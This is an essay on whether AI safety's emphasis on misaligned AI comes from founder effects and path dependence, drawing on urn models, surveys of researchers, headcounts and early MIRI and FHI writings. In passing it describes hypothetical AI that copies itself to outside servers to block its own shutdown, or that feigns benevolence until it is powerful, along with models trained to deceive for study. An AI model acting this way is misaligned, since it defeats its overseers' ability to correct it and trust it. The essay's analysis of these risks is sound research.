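# Founder Effects and Path Dependence in AI Safety's Choice of Threats

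## What path dependence means and how it could be detected

The field of AI safety tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence through research and policy work. It began with a handful of writers and small nonprofits around the turn of the century, and now has its own funders, training programs and research teams inside the leading AI companies. It has given the most attention to the danger that an AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended and do enormous damage in the process. It has given less attention to people who use AI to do harm, small groups who might use it to seize power, and slower damage to society.

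One explanation for AI safety's emphasis on misaligned AI is that people compared the dangers and judged this one the worst, or the one that most needed more people working on it. Another is that the field's founders happened to worry about misaligned AI and hired and funded others who shared the worry, and the emphasis stayed. Each explanation may be partly right. Both are consistent with the emphasis, so finding evidence that favors one over the other takes some care.

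### The threats and the field

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and therefore what would prevent it. Researchers who test AI models against hostile users already use the term to mean a description of an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). In the wider debate, the attacker may be the AI itself, or there may be no attacker.

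Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend; older texts call the resulting harms "accident risks". For example, an agent told to keep a company's computers running might copy itself to outside servers and block its own shutdown, because it could not do its job if it were switched off. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist group gets a model's help in making a pathogen. Human power concentration means that a small group of people uses AI to gain extreme and lasting control over others. For example, a president who commands machines instead of soldiers does not have to worry that the army will refuse to carry out a coup. Structural risk arises from interactions among many actors and AI systems, rather than from one faulty system or malicious user. Two rival militaries might each hand decisions to ever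 faster software because the other has, and a false alarm could then become a war before anyone can step in. Social harms include loss of privacy and bias, as when a hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group.

Different threats call for quite different remedies. A system that does exactly what its operator wants solves the misalignment problem but does not prevent misuse, and it might make a coup easier. When a field settles on one threat model, it therefore also largely settles which research looks useful and which skills it needs.

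The AI safety field consists of the people and organizations whose stated purpose is to reduce large-scale danger from advanced AI, and their funders. It includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations devoted to AI risk, safety teams at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some university groups and policy institutes. It also includes the field's largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, supplied much of the field's early money and many of its early recruits. Most scholars of fairness and accountability in machine learning and most national security analysts who study biological weapons or cyberattacks are outside the field, though their subjects overlap with it.

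Where people draw the boundary of AI safety is already evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from the most natural definition, which they call the Safety Conception. On this definition, AI safety consists of all projects that aim to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so research on biased hiring software counts as much as research on rogue agents. In practice, they argue, the field often uses a narrower definition, the Catastrophic Conception, which limits AI safety wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. They quote a 2021 research agenda by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", and a 2024 study of the community that describes its members as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". They list bias, misinformation, privacy and the private concentration of power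 and resources among the topics that the field often treats as marginal.

This evidence consists of quotations rather than a count, and another reader might have picked different ones. Definitions that lean toward catastrophe also do not necessarily lean toward misalignment, since an engineered pandemic is a catastrophe too, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves count large-scale terrorism as catastrophic. But some of the definitions they collect do point to misalignment. According to the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, it was created because misaligned AIs may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced. In an influential 2016 agenda, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. Read strictly, that phrase may not cover a model that does exactly what a terrorist asks.

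The meanings of the labels also change. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. So the field's name is at best a rough guide to its priorities. But the name also has effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that disciplinary boundaries shape what researchers read, whom they work with and whom policymakers treat as experts. A definition that one generation of researchers writes to describe its own interests can therefore shape what the next generation reads.

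### Founders, keyboards and lock-in

The term "founder effect" comes from population genetics, where the biologist Ernst Mayr set out the idea in full in 1942. When a few individuals leave a large population and start a new one, they carry only a sample of its genes, and small samples are often lopsided. If half of a large population is red and half blue, three random migrants will all be the same color one time in four. Their descendants will be that color too, even though it gave no survival advantage.

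The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed in 1965 that organizations tend to keep features of the period in which they began, which later writers called imprinting. Marquis (2019), in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, describes imprinting as a process in which prominent features of the surroundings affect an organization during a sensitive period, and the effects persist, sometimes for hundreds of years. The sensitive period is usually the organization's founding, but it can also be a major transition, such as a change in its main business. In a field of research, the founder effect means that the particular traits or concerns of a small starting group persist in the larger population that grows from it.

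Path dependence is the broader notion. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on early events or their order, so that a different start could have led to a different lasting result. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard, whose history David (1985) tells in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its type bars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with the QWERTY layout, and designs that avoided the jamming problem were already emerging. The inventors of touch typing then built their method around Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines that typists could already use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry had nearly settled on QWERTY, even though the mechanical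 reason for it was disappearing.

David attributed QWERTY's persistence to three conditions. Typists' training had to match the keyboard layout, each new QWERTY user made the layout cheaper for the next, and trained typists could not easily retrain. Research has rough equivalents. Papers build on one another's concepts, students enter areas where they can find supervisors, and someone who has spent ten years on deceptive AI cannot easily become a biosecurity expert.

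Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled this mechanism. Buyers arrive in random order, some preferring technology A and others B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. In a version that Puffert tabulates in *Path Dependence*, a buyer's favorite starts with a payoff of 10 and the rival with 8, and every ten adoptions of a technology add one point to its payoff. While adoption numbers stay close, all buyers choose their favorite. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even buyers who prefer B gain more from A, so nobody chooses B after that. Economists call this lock-in, where changing course is so hard that a choice persists even after the reasons for it weaken. Arthur warned historians that people tend to explain a technology's dominance by looking for the quality that made it win, an inference that fails when adoption itself improves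 the technology.

Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the concept had become "a trendy way to say that history matters". Page separates two claims that people confuse. History may affect what happens in a given year, or it may affect where things end up in the long run. Whether farmers or gold miners moved first determined which parts of the American West filled up in 1852, but settlers would probably have reached California either way. The long-run claim is much harder to establish. By the Ergodic Theorem, a process has a single long-run distribution, regardless of its early history, if it has a finite number of possible states, its rules stay the same, and it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Researchers can and do change topics, so anyone who claims that the founders of AI safety permanently fixed its priorities needs to explain which condition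 fails.

### Two researchers in an urn

George Pólya's urn model shows how much the start of a process can affect its later course. An urn holds one brown ball and one maroon ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats. A research field would grow the same way if it began with one misalignment researcher and one misuse researcher, and each newcomer met a random member and took up that member's topic.

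Suppose a field has two founders, one working on misalignment and the other on a different topic, and each newcomer picks a topic with probability equal to its current share of researchers. The first newcomer picks misalignment with probability 1/2. If the first does, the second picks it with probability 2/3, and if both do, the third picks it with probability 3/4. The chance that the first eight newcomers all choose misalignment is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 8/9 = 1/9, compared with 1/256 if each had tossed a fair coin. After n newcomers, every possible split between the two topics has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). As the field grows, the misalignment share settles at a value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A field with 10 percent of its researchers on misalignment is therefore as likely as one with 90 percent, even though neither founder had the better argument.

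Suppose instead that the field starts with three misalignment researchers and one misuse researcher. Misalignment's long-run share x then follows a Beta(3,1) distribution, with density 3x², so the chance that it ends below any given x is x³. Its mean is 75 percent, the same as the founding share. Misalignment ends up with more than half the field with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 percent, and with more than nine-tenths of it in 27 percent of histories. Smaller founding groups leave more to chance in this model, as they do in genetics. With thirty misalignment founders and ten misuse founders, the mean is still 75 percent, but the standard deviation falls from about 19 percentage points to 7.

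The even start is path dependence with no founder effect in it, since the founders favored neither topic and early chance did all the work. The three-to-one start adds the founder effect. (Page would object to the first label. In the urn only the number of earlier choices counts and not their order, and Page reserves "path dependence" for cases where order can matter too.)

If every newcomer instead weighed the threats independently and picked misalignment on its merits with a fixed probability p, the share of the field working on misalignment would converge to p from any start. With p at one half, a field that began with three people on misalignment and one on another threat would be expected to have 51 percent on misalignment after a hundred arrivals. Newcomers who look for neglected problems, those that receive little effort relative to their size, would also undo a lopsided start. In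 what Page calls the Balancing Process, each draw adds a ball of the opposite color, and the urn returns to an even split.

Real newcomers presumably do some of each. Suppose nine in ten copy and one in ten chooses on merit, again with p at one half. The misalignment share eventually approaches 50 percent, but extremely slowly. When a field that began three to one for misalignment has grown from four people to a thousand, about 58 percent of the founders' original tilt remains, and the expected misalignment share is still about 65 percent. If only half of the newcomers copy, about 7 percent of the tilt remains. So the founders can matter a great deal for decades even if their influence would eventually disappear. Page similarly concedes that the time to equilibrium may be so long that the equilibrium is a meaningless prediction.

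An observer who sees only the order in which one field's recruits chose their topics cannot tell copying from independent judgment, however long the record. The copying process with one founder on each side produces exactly the same sequences of choices, with the same probabilities, as a process in which p is drawn once at random between 0 and 1 and every newcomer then independently chooses the first side with probability p. Evidence that distinguishes the two has to come from the reasons people gave, from disturbances to the process, or from a second run of it.

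### An accident can still be right

Why the priority arose, why it has persisted, and whether it is justified are separate questions. A field might have come to misalignment by accident and still be right to work on it. It might also have chosen misalignment after careful thought, then stayed with it out of habit after the reasons had weakened.

In economics, Liebowitz and Margolis drew the same distinction in their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They objected that writers on path dependence treated "this outcome depended on history" as if it meant "this outcome is a mistake", and they separated three cases. In the first, an arbitrary start does no harm, as when a child parts his hair on the left and keeps doing so for life. In the second, a choice turns out badly but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, a better option was known and feasible, but people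 failed to take it. Only the third is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that it happens often, since whoever spots a large avoidable loss can usually profit by fixing it. They also disputed the keyboard story. According to Puffert, they showed that the evidence for a dramatically better rival layout came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put that layout's advantage at two to six percent at most.

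David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, wrote that the classification had limited use for historical study and was misleading for policy. Puffert adds that the interesting cases usually involve poor foresight, because a standard may win before anyone knows what the alternatives would have been worth.

Even if AI safety's focus on misalignment began by accident, that is no argument against working on misalignment. The reassuring part of the objection applies less well to AI safety. The owner of a superior technology can sell it below cost at first and earn the money back later, but nobody owns research on power concentration or can recoup an early investment in it. A donor who saw the need might fund the early work instead. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves limited their conclusion to private markets and wrote that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

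Research on a threat may also make that threat a better one to work on, just as the technologies Arthur describes get better because people adopt them. After twenty years of work on misalignment, there are methods, datasets and mentors, so a newcomer today might do more good there than on a threat that was equally promising at the start. Her choice would be justified on its merits, but it would still result from what the founders chose to work on.

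### Five tests

Deliberate prioritization means choosing a threat because it compared favorably with the alternatives, and being ready to change that choice when the comparison changes. Both this definition and the copying models have observable consequences.

One way to detect path dependence is to compare how much work researchers do on each threat with how dangerous they think it is. If they choose on merit, the two should roughly match, after an allowance for how much an extra person can help. Someone may believe that misuse is the larger danger and still work on misalignment, for example, because governments already employ people to stop terrorists. A large gap that this allowance doesn't explain would point to the influence of money, habit or hiring. A close match would not rule out path dependence, because newcomers can copy beliefs along with topics, or join only if they already hold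 those beliefs.

A second test is whether the founders and early funders compared misalignment with misuse, power concentration and other threats before they committed money and staff. A comparison from before the decision supports the merit account if it names the alternatives and gives reasons for the ranking. A justification from five years later is weak evidence, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already do. Missing documents are also weak evidence against the merit account, because small groups often settle things in conversation.

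Another test is whether the field's priority changes when the arguments for it change. The early case for worrying about misalignment rested on particular claims about how AI would develop, and some of those claims have held up better than others. If the field chose its priority on merit, that priority should shift when an important premise fails or a rival threat becomes more pressing. The shift should be easier to see among new recruits than in the field as a whole. Suppose that 75 percent of a field of 1,000 people work on misalignment, and the arguments change so that only half of new recruits should choose it. After 250 recruits join, the overall share has fallen only to 70 percent, which an observer could easily mistake for inertia, while the share among recruits has fallen from 75 percent to 50.

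Shocks to funding or staff come closest to an experiment. If a large funder collapses or a group of senior researchers leaves, the arguments about which threat is worst stay the same. Under the merit account, the field may shrink, but the balance between threats should hold or soon recover. If the threats favored by the funder or the departing researchers instead lose share and don't regain it, those people were sustaining the balance. This test works only if the shock affects some threats more than others, since a funder who backed every threat in proportion to its share of the field could disappear without shifting the balance under either account.

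The last test is to compare AI safety with groups that have thought hard about dangerous AI but had different founders, such as arms control specialists, computer security researchers, scholars of algorithmic fairness, and government scientists in several countries. It would strongly support the merit account if these groups independently came to prioritize misalignment, and the founder effect if each ranked its own founders' old concern first. Groups that have read the same books or taken grants from the same funders are not independent, however, so their agreement may reflect copying. Groups may also differ for good reasons, since an agency with a legal duty to prevent terrorism ought to spend more on misuse than a nonprofit free to work on anything.

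## How the field's effort compares with its researchers' beliefs

Surveys give a fair idea of what AI safety researchers believe. Their effort is harder to measure, because nobody seems to have counted the field's people or money by threat model.

### Beliefs in 2020

The most detailed survey of how the field ranks different threats is now six years old. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported the answers of 75 AI safety and governance researchers, out of 135 contacted in August 2020. The researchers worked independently or at places such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. None of the twelve organizations the paper names is an AI company, so the survey may have missed the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

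Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, roughly meaning that humanity had died out or permanently lost control of its future. They then gave the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. Three involve misalignment. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world. In another, training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The other two scenarios are a war that would not have happened without AI and deliberate misuse of AI.

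None of the five scenarios stood out, with a median probability between 10 and 12.5 percent for each. The median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. When Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's figures for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50 percent. The mean for each of the five was between 15 and 18 percent, so war and misuse together came to 30 to 36 percent. This group therefore thought misalignment was a larger danger than war and misuse combined, by about three to two.

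Scott Alexander saw the survey's unpublished full version and described it in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The median respondent put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent, and individual answers ran from 0.1 percent to 100. People in policy jobs worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and technical people worried more about alignment failures, a difference of perhaps 10 percent against 15. Because the survey was taken only once, it can't show whether people chose jobs to suit their worries or came to worry about what their colleagues talk about.

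The 50 percent total also depends on what counts as misalignment. Alexander illustrates the scenario about measurable goals with a robot policeman that lowers the crime rate by making crimes hard to report. Nobody intended that goal, which makes it misalignment. But the catastrophe comes from a whole society of such systems, each pursuing its own metric, which looks a lot like structural risk. If the scenario is counted as structural risk instead, the mean for misalignment drops to between 30 and 36 percent, level with war and misuse.

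Respondents disagreed widely. Ninety-six percent gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 percent or less, and 64 percent did so for at least three. Yet every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. On average, answers were 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean for their scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different cause, the average would have been about 28 points. Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale where 0 meant choosing answers at random and 6 meant being as sure as they would be about a fair die. In the LessWrong comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the team acknowledged problems with overlap between the scenarios and said that readers should treat the results only as "signposts".

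Clarke and colleagues thought the field's attention did not match these beliefs. The "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, though respondents thought it no more likely, and almost all the others had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Since their first year in the field, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate of the probability of "Superintelligence", perhaps only because they had come to expect that something else would happen first. The extra scrutiny is roughly what a founder effect would produce, since the scenario goes back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings helped start the field. But two of the four scenarios with less scrutiny are also about misalignment, so the mismatch is weak evidence that misalignment as a whole got too much attention.

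### Beliefs in 2026

No later survey has repeated the 2020 questions. People in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) most often described a takeover by misaligned AI as the most likely route to catastrophe, though some gave a structural account. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), Hutchinson observed that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, had moved toward risks such as extreme power concentration. Hutchinson suspects the reasons are partly sociological.

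William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, replied under Hutchinson's post on May 20, 2026 with a small poll from that February's Summit on Existential Security. He had asked attendees to imagine placing a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas. The 16 who answered put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after the arrival of human-level AI, and biological risks came fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that the respondents were probably not typical.

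The organizers' own survey for the same summit was larger, with 59 attendees who let the organizers publish their answers. They rated whether the community should spend more or less on each risk, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more spending on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. That slight preference for less came almost entirely from people who don't expect AI to be able to do nearly all jobs until after 2032. Those who expect it sooner leaned toward spending more. Only 15 percent of respondents put technical safety research among the three subfields that most needed extra resources, which placed it tenth out of 14.

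One critic objected that the summit, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, had selected people who already shared an outlook and then given them memos promoting human takeover as a priority. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. If the critic is right, the focus on human takeover may be spreading by the same kind of copying that could explain the field's older priority.

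The 2020 and 2026 questions also differ. Clarke and colleagues wanted to know how likely each catastrophe was, while the summit surveys were about where the next person or dollar should go. Someone who thinks misalignment three times as likely as a human takeover could still rank human takeover first, because hardly anyone works on it. So the two sets of answers don't establish that anybody changed their mind about which danger is greater. (They also say nothing about AI researchers at large, of whom only 3 percent told Responsible AI UK, for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that out-of-control AI was their greatest worry.)

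### Counting people and events

In the same reply, MacAskill guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labor into AI safety as into AI-enabled extreme human power concentration. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives figures consistent with his guess. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and tens on many other risks. A few dozen people at a handful of organizations work on power concentration, and fewer do so full time. The two estimates are not really independent, because MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours.

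"AI safety" in MacAskill's comparison also covers more than misalignment. By one 2025 estimate, the field had about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The policy staff might be drafting rules against misaligned AI, engineered viruses or both. If 80,000 Hours' figure of 1,000 is right, it probably includes several hundred of these policy staff.

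Even so, the gap for power concentration looks too large to come from rough counting alone. Respondents to the 2020 survey gave misalignment about half of the probability and misuse 15 to 18 percent. Alexander took misuse to include dictators and billionaires who use AI to entrench themselves. If such cases made up only a third of misuse, misalignment would be about nine times as likely as human power concentration. Yet 1,000 people work on misalignment and perhaps 30 on power concentration, a ratio of about 33 to 1. This comparison is rough because the headcounts come from years after the survey. The same comparison isn't possible for misuse as a whole, because nobody has a headcount for it.

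A 2026 dataset of the field's history covers 323 events and 129 actors from 2005 to June 2026. It records foundings, publications, grants and public statements, each with a source, and sorts them into 18 research directions. Foundational and strategic work fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent.

These percentages are a poor measure of effort. The first is based on six events out of nine. The compiler recorded recent years in far more detail than early ones, and warns that a high count for a year may partly reflect a more thorough search. The events are also not weighted by size, so a three-person startup counts as much as a national institute.

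The larger obstacle is that we often can't infer which threat a project addresses from its research direction. For 2024 to mid-2026, the dataset has 82 events other than grants. Six concern "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave in order to study how this happens, and these clearly belong under misalignment. Another 59 concern governance, interpretability, evaluations or robustness, and could address almost any threat. Misalignment's share is 7 percent if none of the 59 counts and 79 percent if they all do, with the other 17 events still to be classified.

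Arb Research's 2025 inventory of technical safety work has the same difficulty, since Arb arranged it by research agenda. Arb also says the inventory mostly caught "legible work on legible problems", the kind that someone can already write a paper about. Early-stage ideas are the most likely to be missing, and work on a newly recognized threat would often be at an early stage.

### Research that serves several threats

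More careful labeling would only partly fix this. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A researcher might use it to check whether a model is hiding goals of its own, or whether an executive secretly trained the model to obey him over everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists interpretability among the ways to detect these "secret loyalties". It also recommends alignment audits, which search a model for hidden objectives, as promising work against power concentration. It makes little sense to ask which of the two threats a team is working on if its method for finding hidden objectives applies to both.

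Evaluations are also hard to assign to a single threat. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is mainly about misuse, and a test of whether it sabotages its operator's work is about misalignment. But the same people often run both, and the same grant may pay for them. In 2024 and 2025 an industry-backed fund gave $9.2 million for biological, cyber and agentic evaluations together. A single capability test can also be relevant to both threats, since a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whether a criminal uses it or it acts on its own.

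Some work helps with one part of a threat while making another part worse. Tighter security at an AI company makes it harder for insiders to tamper with a model, but it also slows the spread of AI to everyone else, which could concentrate power. 80,000 Hours expects the net effect to be less concentration of power, but that is a judgment about consequences that no one could settle from a database entry.

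Surveys of belief also use overlapping categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 AI experts from well beyond the safety field, ranks "dangerous capabilities" and "power centralization" among the five most severe harms of the next five years. But one expert quoted on dangerous capabilities in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* discusses both systems that are hard to control and catastrophic misuse.

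Maxime Riche, a reader of the 2020 survey, tried to get around the problem by assigning each scenario to a field of work. Riche calculated that if only the size of the problem counted, work on cooperation would be worth half as much as work on hard alignment problems. Clarke replied in 2023 that fields and scenarios do not match one to one, and that better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Clarke thought it more useful to compare specific plans.

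It might be better to ask researchers what they would do if someone solved misalignment tomorrow. If an interpretability team would carry on unchanged, misalignment is not really the reason for its work, even if the team gave that reason in its grant application. No survey of the field seems to have included this question.

### Equal dangers, unequal effort

Even if an accurate count showed a large gap between researchers' beliefs and the field's effort, the gap might be deliberate. 80,000 Hours judges problems by their scale, solvability and neglectedness, and the last two can justify putting far more effort into one of two equally serious dangers.

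Suppose everyone in the field thinks misalignment and misuse are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. The field has 1,000 people to assign between them. Outside the field, 500 government staff work on misuse and nobody works on misalignment. Let the value of one more person on a threat be pt/n, where p is the threat's likelihood, t is its tractability (how much a given increase in effort helps) and n is the number of people already working on it. Dividing by n accounts for diminishing returns, since the first people to work on a threat take the most useful projects.

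Even if the field believes misalignment and misuse are equally dangerous, how it should divide its people depends on how tractable each threat is. In the best split, one more person would do as much good on either threat. If the threats are equally tractable, each should have 750 of the 1,500 people. The government's 500 already work on misuse, so the field should send 750 of its own people to misalignment and 250 to misuse. If misalignment is twice as tractable, it should have 1,000 people and misuse 500. The government's people are then enough for misuse, and all of the field's people should work on misalignment. If misuse is twice as tractable, the field should split its people evenly between the two.

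At least one respondent to the summit organizers' survey reasoned this way. The respondent wrote that national security agencies will probably handle AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, so the field should give less attention to it than to the risk of an authoritarian state, which those agencies are more likely to cause than prevent.

Power concentration is a harder case for the merit account. With 1,000 people working on misalignment and 30 on power concentration, the split is right only if pt is about 33 times as large for misalignment. If misalignment is nine times as likely, as in the rough reading of the 2020 survey, it must also be nearly four times as tractable. That could be true, and 80,000 Hours, an influential organization, partly defends the low headcount. It says there are not yet any interventions against power concentration that it would confidently steer lots of people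 toward. It also worries that the work could backfire, for example by giving ideas to people who want power, or by strengthening government oversight of AI companies in a way that makes it easier for officials to seize control. For now it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

The summit answers are better evidence of a misallocation than the 2020 probabilities, because deciding where extra resources should go involves weighing tractability and neglectedness. Attendees who thought the current split was right would have had little reason to single out human takeover for more resources. But their answers concern the split in 2026. They would give the same answers if the field had chosen well ten years ago and researchers had recently changed their minds, while staff and projects were still catching up.

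The low tractability of power concentration may be partly a result of past neglect, since 80,000 Hours attributes the shortage of proven interventions to how little dedicated work anyone has done on the problem.

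## What the first organizations passed on

Power concentration already got little attention in the field's first decade, when very little had been written about dangerous AI. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff attribute most of the early influential articles to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

A founder effect would have worked through those articles. A few people describe a danger, and newcomers learn the subject from their texts, pick up the vocabulary and standard examples, and work on the questions left open. If that happened, it matters whether the first writers overlooked misuse, states and arms races, or discussed them and found few followers.

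### From building AI to worrying about it

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The founders wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI, they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so they saw no reason to hold back. Yudkowsky later examined this assumption and decided he had been completely wrong. The institute turned to what he called "Friendly AI" (the term "alignment" came more than a decade later), the problem of building an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it rewrites itself.

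MIRI dates this change to around 2003, and Campos and Schiff date it to 2005, but it was probably gradual. Yudkowsky had already written a long design document, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001. Until 2006, the institute's tax filings, quoted in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2008 it supported the launch of OpenCog, a project to build general AI. So the founders had friendliness in mind almost from the start, and they kept some interest in building AI for most of the decade.

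This history may help explain which danger they noticed. Someone who plans to build a superintelligence himself has more reason to ask whether it will do what he means than to ask what someone with worse intentions would do with it.

### What the early texts covered

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI in 2005, considered a wider range of threats. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he listed, roughly in order of probability, ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, describing how a malicious person might release self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which would eat the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, and a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. But he did argue that malicious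 use of nanotechnology was a bigger concern than accidents, since responsible engineering can prevent most accidents. He also warned of an arms race between states.

Bostrom also listed futures in which humanity's successors survive but achieve only a small part of what they could have. One is a takeover by a superintelligence with faulty goals. The next is a repressive world government, which a small group might form if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. So in 2002, one of the field's founding texts listed misalignment and human power concentration together, and Bostrom thought both deserved serious attention.

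Yudkowsky narrowed the problem in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) reasoned that few people would choose to destroy the world, so the worrying case is that someone does it by mistake. The mistake could be a technical failure, where the AI does not work the way its makers think it does, or a philosophical failure, where they succeed in building the wrong thing. Even in his political example, programmers might build communism into an AI because they sincerely expected it to make people happy.

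He also expected a sharp jump in ability, because an AI that improves its own code also gets better at improving it. If the jump is large enough, relations among rival systems hardly matter, because the first AI to make it determines the future. The three parts of the problem therefore supported one another. The jump leaves one powerful agent, whose goals decide everything, and he thought those goals were most likely to be bad by mistake. He also thought it was better to solve AI before nanotechnology, Bostrom's leading danger, because Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help anyone build Friendly AI.

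This was an argument for treating malicious users and interacting systems as secondary, and it suggests that the founders had thought of them. But the argument is incomplete because quite a few people have wanted to rule the world, even if few want to destroy it. Wanting to rule it would be enough to make Bostrom's small group with a superintelligence dangerous.

By 2010 the institute had a short public statement of the problem, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they wrote that an AI might kill people because it had other uses for the energy they need. It might also pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. They warned that an intelligence explosion could move too fast for researchers and policymakers to keep up. They mentioned arms races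 once, at the end of a list of research topics, and did not discuss people who would use AI to do harm.

One of the co-authors, Carl Shulman, did study states. He gave a conference paper on arms control and intelligence explosions in 2009, and Shulman (2011) considered whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. He found that history offers little guidance. Before the first atomic test, for example, calculations had already suggested that the bomb was extremely unlikely to set the atmosphere on fire, so nobody had to choose between building it and avoiding a catastrophe. The 2010 statement raised a similar worry about arms races, that the winner might be whoever cared least about safety. In both cases, competition between states makes an accident more likely, which is a different threat from a state that builds an obedient AI and uses it to dominate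 everyone else.

Published texts may also understate how much people worried about states. In an early online discussion, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the writer reports that a friend warned against publicizing the idea because governments might take it seriously and start racing sooner. If others reasoned the same way, some of the silence was deliberate.

### How newcomers learned the problem

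Yudkowsky wrote in his 2006 draft that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject to cite. Newcomers therefore had little to read besides him and Bostrom. The 2010 statement ended with six recommended works, three of them by Bostrom. One of those was the 2002 survey, so a reader who followed the recommendations would at least have come across the broader list of threats.

Most people probably arrived through blogs. Yudkowsky began posting on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and his essays there led to LessWrong, a community site that opened in February 2009. The essays, known as the Sequences, were mostly about how to think clearly, and AI was one of several other subjects. Recruitment was also part of the plan. In 2003, Yudkowsky had told a mailing list that he hoped to attract talent with a book on rationality. *The Singularity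 Wars* describes the institute's work on LessWrong and rationality as a tactic to bring in committed researchers and organizers. Many participants in the institute's visiting fellows program first heard of it through the site. In a project called Rerunning the Sequences, readers reread the essays in order and discussed each one.

Readers also had reasons to trust Yudkowsky more than an ordinary blogger. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he had developed many of the first arguments about AI risk and had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else, and many people consider both facts when deciding how much to defer to him. In a 2013 blog post quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI wrote of a "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition that dominates the topic today".

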